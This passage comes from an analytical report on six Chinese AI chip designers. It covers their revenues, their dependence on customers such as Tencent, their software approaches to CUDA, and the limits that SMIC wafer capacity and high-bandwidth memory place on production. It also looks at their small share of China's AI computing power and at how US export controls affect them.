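| 2025 | 990 | 83.79% | 830 | 161 |

All of Enflame's growth in 2025 came from Tencent. Sales to other customers fell by nearly two-thirds, mostly because Enflame sold fewer complete computing clusters.

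Large internet companies test a new chip for years before they order it in volume, and Tencent has worked with Enflame since 2019. Enflame's engineers could tune their software on Tencent services with very large numbers of users, and Tencent's purchases provided revenue while Enflame was losing money. Switching to another supplier would take Tencent time and engineering work, which gives Enflame some protection.

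Enflame gets 84% of its revenue from Tencent, so it could lose sales if Tencent cuts its budget, finds a better chip or gets more from Nvidia. Enflame would also find it hard to refuse a lower price, since Tencent could replace part of its chip supply far more easily than Enflame could replace Tencent's orders. In April 2026, one other internet company had placed a small test order and a second was negotiating a volume order. Until such orders grow, Enflame's sales mostly reflect Tencent's decisions and are weak evidence of wider demand.

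Enflame went public in Shanghai on 11 September 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *Tencent-backed chipmaker Enflame nearly triples in its Shanghai debut* that the company raised about 6.12 billion yuan and its shares closed 179% above the offer price. The sale reduced Tencent's stake from about 20% to 17.95%, according to China Money Network's *Enflame Technology Skyrockets 200% in Shanghai IPO* (2026).

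Enflame's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 2.33 billion yuan, more than four times the figure a year earlier, and its net loss was 754 million yuan. The quarterly loss is shrinking and was 122 million yuan in the third quarter. Enflame has told investors to expect its first annual profit in 2026 or 2027. A profit in 2026 would require a fourth-quarter net profit of more than 754 million yuan, so 2027 is much more likely.

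### Iluvatar CoreX

Iluvatar CoreX sells two lines of chips, TianGai for training and ZhiKai for inference. It announced the TianGai 100 in 2021, before the US controls, and TSMC made it on a 7-nanometre process. Iluvatar rated it at 147 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is about 0.15 H100e if the speed doubles at 8 bits, and it scores 2,352 on the US measure, just under the less strict band. Iluvatar thus had a nearly compliant chip without a redesign, though the chip's density could still have brought it under the rules. It is less clear where Iluvatar has had its later chips made.

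By June 2025 Iluvatar had delivered 52,000 chips to 290 customers in fields such as finance, healthcare and transport, according to an article published by the World Internet Conference, an industry body based in Beijing. That averages about 180 chips per customer, far too few to train a large language model in a reasonable time. A few buyers may account for most of the chips, but Iluvatar looks much less exposed to a single customer than Enflame, though it has to support many small installations.

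Iluvatar had revenue of 1.03 billion yuan in 2025 and lost almost as much. Yicai Global's *China's GPU Sector Advances in First Half* (2026) reports that the company made a net profit of 106 million yuan in the first half of 2026 on revenue of 946 million, up 192%. It spent 559 million yuan on research. To earn 106 million from chips after that expense, Iluvatar would have needed a gross margin above 70%, even before paying for sales and administration. MetaX's gross margin was 57%, so some of Iluvatar's profit probably came from other income.

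### Running software written for CUDA

A customer who replaces Nvidia chips also has to move any software written for CUDA. MetaX tries to make this easy with a compatible programming layer called MXMACA. Its functions closely match CUDA's, so developers can use MetaX's compiler to compile existing source code for MetaX chips. 中财网 reports that more than 6,000 CUDA applications are compatible. Iluvatar also has its own software, which Enflame describes as compatible with mainstream Chinese and foreign platforms.

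Enflame's software, TopsRider, connects through higher-level frameworks such as PyTorch instead of following CUDA. A PyTorch model consists largely of standard operations, such as multiplying two matrices. TopsRider replaces each one with Enflame's own version, and Enflame has optimised about 1,600 operations. If a developer has written a custom operation directly in CUDA, someone has to rewrite it for Enflame's chips.

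Enflame argues against CUDA compatibility because Nvidia keeps changing CUDA, so each new version can break a compatible layer, and customers who keep writing CUDA code remain tied to Nvidia. It also argues that moving software has become easier because most applications now rely on about ten families of large models with similar designs. Enflame says one engineer can move a moderately complex application in one day.

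Enflame has an interest in this argument, and its one-day estimate has not been independently tested. Compatibility still seems the better choice for a supplier with many small customers that can't each afford to rewrite their code. Enflame's approach suits a customer like Tencent, which runs a limited set of applications at very large scale and has engineers to tune them. The two designs are also becoming more alike. Enflame plans to support GPU-style programming in its fifth-generation chips, and Nvidia has been adding specialised AI circuits to its GPUs for years.

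Counts of supported models and applications are poor evidence of speed. 金融界 mentions strong results for MetaX in tests by a national laboratory but gives no numbers. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences provided a more useful test by training two language models on hundreds of MetaX C550s, close relatives of the C500. Their *SpikingBrain Technical Report* (2025) describes weeks of stable training, after they developed software libraries and ways of dividing the work specifically for MetaX's hardware.

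The smaller SpikingBrain model, with about 7 billion parameters, used 23.4% of the MetaX chips' peak arithmetic speed. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model on Nvidia H100s. The comparison is rough because SpikingBrain's unusual design may be harder to run efficiently. The researchers also started from an existing Qwen model rather than pre-training from scratch. Still, the result suggests that a MetaX cluster can train a language model reliably, and that its real speed may fall further behind Nvidia's than the specifications imply.

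### Comparison with the companies on the Entity List

The two groups differ most clearly in their access to foreign foundries. Moore Threads lost access in October 2023, when BIS listed the company, while MetaX kept it for its main product until about November 2024. Staying off the list therefore gave MetaX roughly 13 more months of access, during which it could build up stock. Biren's case is different because the performance thresholds had already cut off its access to TSMC before it was listed.

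Other limits apply to both groups. A 2026 commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute, describes restricted access to advanced manufacturing and dependence on foreign design software as problems for China's AI chip companies in general. Product timing doesn't clearly favour either group. Biren launched three chips between 2023 and 2025, while MetaX was still selling the C500 series. Both companies scheduled their first chips with dedicated 8-bit floating-point circuits for 2026.

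The table compares sales and profits. It leaves out Hygon, whose totals include CPUs.

| Company | On the Entity List | Revenue, 2025 (billion yuan) | Revenue, first half of 2026 (billion yuan) | Multiple of first half of 2025 | Net result, first half of 2026 (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biren | Yes | 1.04 | 1.24 | 21 | −377 |
| Moore Threads | Yes | 1.51 | 1.74 | 2.5 | −12 |
| MetaX | No | 1.64 | 1.32 | 1.4 | 612 |
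| Enflame | No | 0.99 | 1.12 | 3.8 | −632 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | No | 1.03 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 106 |

Being on the list has not obviously hurt sales. Biren and Moore Threads, which are on it, more than tripled their combined revenue in 2025, while MetaX and Enflame, which are not, together grew by about 80%. Some of the faster growth could be a recovery, because if the listing held back sales in 2023 and 2024, growth in 2025 started from a lower base.

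Profits don't separate the companies on the list from those off it either. *MetaX posts first-half profit while China's AI GPU rivals split* (Li, 2026) describes a growing divide between profitable chipmakers and those still absorbing heavy research costs, but both groups include companies of each kind. Enflame, which was not on the list, had the largest loss in the table, while Hygon, on the list since 2019, is comfortably profitable.

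Six companies are too few, and too different, to isolate the effect of being put on the Entity List. Hygon had an established CPU business, and Enflame had Tencent's backing. BIS also didn't choose at random. If it picked the companies it considered most capable, they might have grown faster than the others anyway. After Biren was put on the list, state-linked investors gave it money that may have offset some of the damage. Companies that weren't on the list changed their behaviour too. MetaX began building a Chinese supply chain early, partly to guard against future restrictions. Since 2025, the shortage of AI chips in China has also helped nearly every company with chips to sell.

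Moore Threads and MetaX are the closest match. Former employees of American GPU companies founded both in 2020, both make GPUs that can run CUDA software, and both went public in December 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, Moore Threads, which is on the list, had revenue of 3.29 billion yuan, compared with 2.82 billion for MetaX. But Moore Threads began with desktop graphics cards and MetaX with data-centre chips, so the difference in revenue could reflect their products as much as the listing.

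## How many chips they can make and what Chinese labs get from them

The six companies supply about 2% of the computing power that Chinese AI labs use, and about 7% of the Chinese-made portion, according to the most detailed estimate available. Their output in 2026 depends on how many wafers and how much memory they can buy, not on demand.

### Competing for SMIC's production lines

Most Chinese designers that have lost access to TSMC now rely on N+2, SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) lists Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Huawei, Cambricon and the chip units of Alibaba (T-Head) and Baidu (Kunlunxin) among the companies using it for their best products. It doesn't mention Hygon, Enflame or Iluvatar.

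SMIC also has newer processes, N+3 and N+4, but TrendForce estimated in December 2025 that only about 20% of the chips made on them worked. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which adds cost and errors. Epoch AI nevertheless reports that Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses N+3. Yields may have improved since TrendForce's estimate, or Huawei may accept losses that a smaller company couldn't afford.

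Poor yields hurt AI accelerators more than phone chips because accelerators are larger. Defects land roughly at random on a wafer, so the share of working dies falls exponentially with die area. If half of 400-square-millimetre dies work, only a quarter of 800-square-millimetre dies will. The wafer also has room for half as many of the larger dies, so it produces a quarter as many good ones. Joining two smaller dies, as Biren does in the BR166, avoids some of this loss, but each finished chip still uses twice the wafer area of the single-die BR106.

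SMIC has little capacity to spare. Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*) and 97.3% in the third (Economic Observer, 2026, *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？*). Both figures include SMIC's older processes. Lin Meibing, an analyst quoted by the Economic Observer, says customers have already taken nearly all advanced-chip capacity for the first half of 2027 and substantial new capacity will arrive only in the second half. SMIC's co-chief executive says popular manufacturing equipment now takes 16 to 24 months to arrive.

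Huawei seems to get priority for manufacturing capacity. A supply-chain source told the Economic Observer that Huawei will account for most deliveries of Chinese AI chips in 2027, followed by T-Head, with the rest divided among many companies. 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a column by a pseudonymous contributor, gives Huawei 43% of N+2 capacity and Cambricon about 11%, and ranks Biren and Moore Threads last in priority. The order is plausible, but the percentages are unreliable because the column equates Huawei's 43% with 15,000 of 70,000 wafers a month, which is 21%.

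The US rule of 19 November 2026 will probably lengthen the queue. A source in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) said some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until that day. TSMC now generally limits affected customers without a US licence to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and won't let them use HBM or advanced packaging. Samsung has also stopped some shipments. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) names Baidu's Kunlun unit and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as Samsung's Chinese customers. If Kunlun and ByteDance move their orders to SMIC, the six will be competing with much larger companies.

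Moving a design to SMIC takes months. Each foundry has its own design rules, so engineers have to redraw parts of the circuit, pay for new masks and test a trial batch. MetaX has already done this for the C600. Enflame and Iluvatar both said after the rule took effect that production was normal, but Enflame's shares fell 20% that day. MetaX's fell almost 15% even though it had already moved the C600, so the falls don't reliably show which companies still depended on foreign foundries.

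### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may limit production more than wafers do. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) argued that China would run out of HBM before it ran out of processors. It estimated that Chinese buyers had acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month before the December 2024 control took full effect. The 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

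Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out around the end of 2025. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs that year if it had enough memory.

The forecast has held up well for Chinese memory but not for Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, of which about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM, 430,000 will use older stock or HBM smuggled in 2025, 80,000 will use newly smuggled HBM, and 750,000 will use no HBM.

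Those 750,000 chips use slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for running leading models at scale. Huawei designed them for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's input. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth than generating the answer.

Both studies mainly cover Huawei, and smaller buyers are probably worse off. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and all of the HBM from XMC, a smaller producer that it estimates will make a tenth as much as CXMT. If that is enough for 240,000 Huawei chips, the remaining quarter of CXMT's HBM would be enough for about 70,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each. Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and the six companies would have to share that quarter.

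The 75% figure is a modelling assumption, but HBM would be plentiful only if the result were far off. Chinese companies other than Huawei shipped roughly 840,000 accelerator cards in 2025. At that volume, most cards would need stockpiled or smuggled HBM, or a different kind of memory.

This may explain why analysts disagree about the main bottleneck. Lin ranks HBM ahead of advanced manufacturing, while Liang and Li (2026) emphasise wafers in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. The bottleneck can differ by product. HBM doesn't limit production of Enflame's S60, which doesn't use it, but MetaX could have C600 processors without enough memory for them.

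### The six companies' share of computing power

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, adds up the chips each company has sold and converts them to H100e. The table groups some of its figures.

| Maker | Chips sold | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,560 | 0.17 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 |
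| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,075 | 0.24 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 | 0.15 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,304 | 0.19 |
| **All six** | **355,000** | **about 63,000** | **0.18** |
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | about 701,000 | 0.56 |
| T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon | 840,000 | about 140,000 | 0.17 |

The six therefore account for about 15% of the chips but 7% of Chinese-made computing power, which totals 904,000 H100e. Most of the difference comes from Huawei, whose 910C is rated at about 0.77 H100e, more than four times the average for the six.

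ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100e. This total includes Chinese chips, about 1.03 million H100e rented in data centres abroad, 460,000 from legal imports and 452,000 from smuggled chips. The six companies supply 2.3% of it. Renting and smuggling are hard to measure, and ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, which would put their share between 1.3% and 3.5%.

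Card counts make the companies look larger, because a small inference card counts the same as a 910C. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) reports that the market research firm IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese-made cards shipped in 2025. Hygon had 5% of them, MetaX 4% and Iluvatar 3%, or about 198,000 cards together.

The sources also disagree on chip counts. IDC's market share figure for MetaX implies about 66,000 cards in 2025, nearly twice the 33,600 C-series units that Caixin reported, though IDC may have included other MetaX products. ChinaTalk's average for Moore Threads is 0.15 H100e per chip, while the company's specifications put its S5000 at about 0.5, so ChinaTalk's average probably reflects mostly older products.

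A bigger problem is that ChinaTalk's counts for the five smaller companies stop around mid-2025. Their sales have grown steeply since then, so their totals must now be much higher. But Huawei has grown too, and Epoch AI expects it to add 880,000 H100e in 2026. If the six companies' cumulative sales reached five times ChinaTalk's figure, or about 316,000 H100e, by the end of that year, they would have about 16% of Chinese-made computing power, and less after counting growth at Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon.

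### What Chinese labs use the chips for

Chinese labs widely use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training. 金融界's *多家国产AI芯片公司三季报营收高增* (2026), an AI-generated article, gives the example of Qujing Technology, which sells access to AI models and runs Chinese chips on a large scale, mainly for prefill. Qujing's co-founder Zhang Mingxing says buyers take nearly every Chinese chip produced, and he expects the shortage to last until 2028 or 2029.

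Inference is easier than pre-training to move away from Nvidia because a company can split it into many separate jobs. If one server fails, the others can continue. In pre-training, a software fault or slow connection can hold up the whole cluster. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

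Shen wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (June 2026) that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. The smaller runs on Hygon, Moore Threads and MetaX hardware don't contradict this. Alibaba has since come closer to being an exception. Its chief executive said on 19 November that the Qwen team was already training its next model on T-Head chips. But the work was unfinished, and "training" might not cover all of pre-training. Alibaba also owns T-Head, so a successful run would provide little evidence about the six independent companies' chips.

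In October 2026, *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger experiment, which trained a model with 1.04 trillion parameters on 12,288 GPUs at about 35% of the chips' peak speed. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text to only a few of its many sub-networks. A GPU can run out of memory when too much text goes to the same sub-networks, so the team's software adjusts memory use during the run to prevent a crash.

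Zhai and colleagues identify the chip only as "our vendor's GPU" and say it has 64 gigabytes of HBM and a peak speed of 480 trillion 16-bit operations per second. These specifications match none of the main Nvidia chips sold in China, so the GPU is probably Chinese. Hygon's K100 also has 64 gigabytes but runs at less than half the speed, and Moore Threads' S5000 has 80 gigabytes. The GPU could be a newer Hygon or MetaX chip, but the specifications aren't enough to establish the maker.

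If the chip doubles its speed at 8 bits, the cluster had a peak performance of about 6,000 H100e. The experiment is good evidence that a very large training job can run efficiently on such hardware. But it measured throughput and didn't report a finished model to compare with China's best.

### Nvidia's access and Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese

Changes in Nvidia's access to China can easily outweigh everything the six produce. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 cut-off. Those chips equal about 224,000 H100e, three and a half times the total for the six, and that figure understates how well suited they are to inference.

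In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the stronger H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Federal Register text requires exporters to certify that American customers have enough supply, that the buyer has adequate security and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips. In April, ChinaTalk still described Chinese orders for the H200 as "in regulatory limbo". About 63,000 H200s would match everything in ChinaTalk's count for the six companies.

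Beijing also affects which chips companies buy. Patel and colleagues attributed falling Chinese interest in the H20 largely to government pressure on technology companies, not to weak demand. Khaleej Times reported that many of the computing centres local governments built in 2025 came with implicit instructions to buy Chinese chips. This helps MetaX, which sells to state-backed centres, but the largest suppliers may gain more. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that analysts expect Huawei and Cambricon to lead the growth. *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* (Liu, 2026) cites analysts who say ByteDance's spending could help some smaller companies, with Iluvatar best placed.

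Until November, Chinese labs could also rent Nvidia chips abroad. The licence rule for foreign subsidiaries, which BIS reaffirmed in May according to CM Trade Law (2026), didn't stop them from renting chips in data centres owned by others. BIS (2026) says the November rule is meant to stop such rentals from getting around its existing controls. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to adjust.

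Labs reacted quickly. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, gave up a contract to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Tencent expects a delay to its Hunyuan model, and Alibaba is using more of its own chips.

The six chipmakers can't replace the overseas computing power that the rule puts at risk. The Economic Observer found that large Chinese companies had built or planned overseas training clusters with nearly 100,000 chips, mostly comparable to Nvidia's B200. At about 2.5 H100e each, that is around 250,000 H100e, four times ChinaTalk's total for the six. Labs seem able to use rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of network delays. A lab can run the whole job inside one foreign data centre, and Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance trained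 its Seed models on a cloud service in the United States.

### Do the controls build up Chinese chipmakers or hold them back?

Some observers argue that the controls created a market for companies that could not otherwise have competed with Nvidia. Cao describes Moore Threads and Hygon as racing to fill the gap the controls left. Nvidia still shipped 55% of the accelerator cards sold in China in 2025, but Chinese companies had reached 41%. Gary Ng, an economist quoted by Shen, accepts that Chinese labs may progress more slowly as a result, but says the country is building an entire domestic supply chain.

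The controls probably aren't the only cause of this. Patel and colleagues point out that Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the controls began, and would keep supporting it even if Nvidia could sell freely. Demand for AI computing has also grown everywhere. Still, Biren and Moore Threads would very likely have sold much less in 2026 if customers could have bought unlimited H200s.

Patel and colleagues argue that the controls do limit how many chips China can produce. Their estimate that Huawei could make more than 5 million chips without the memory shortage is speculative, and Huawei found more ways around the shortage than they expected. But Epoch AI estimates that even with those workarounds, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

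Evidence from Biren suggests a similar limit among the six. Its BR100 roughly matched the H100 on paper, but the chips it had sold by mid-2025 averaged about 0.19 H100e, by ChinaTalk's figures. Some of that drop could reflect Biren's design choices, but the US performance thresholds and the loss of access to TSMC are the most obvious causes.

The two arguments are compatible, since the controls can increase a company's sales while making its chips slower and scarcer. The protected market has probably affected the six companies' revenue more than the limits on their chips so far, because customers will pay for weaker chips when they can't get Nvidia's. The controls have almost certainly left Chinese labs with less computing power overall, because the six have supplied too little to make up for the Nvidia chips the labs could otherwise have bought.

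It is harder to say whether the extra revenue will eventually let Chinese companies catch up. It can pay for better designs and software fairly quickly, but it can't buy many more advanced wafers before the second half of 2027. Expanding the memory supply will take longer. Even in an optimistic scenario where China's HBM wafer capacity grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would produce only 12% to 18% as much in 2030 as Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.
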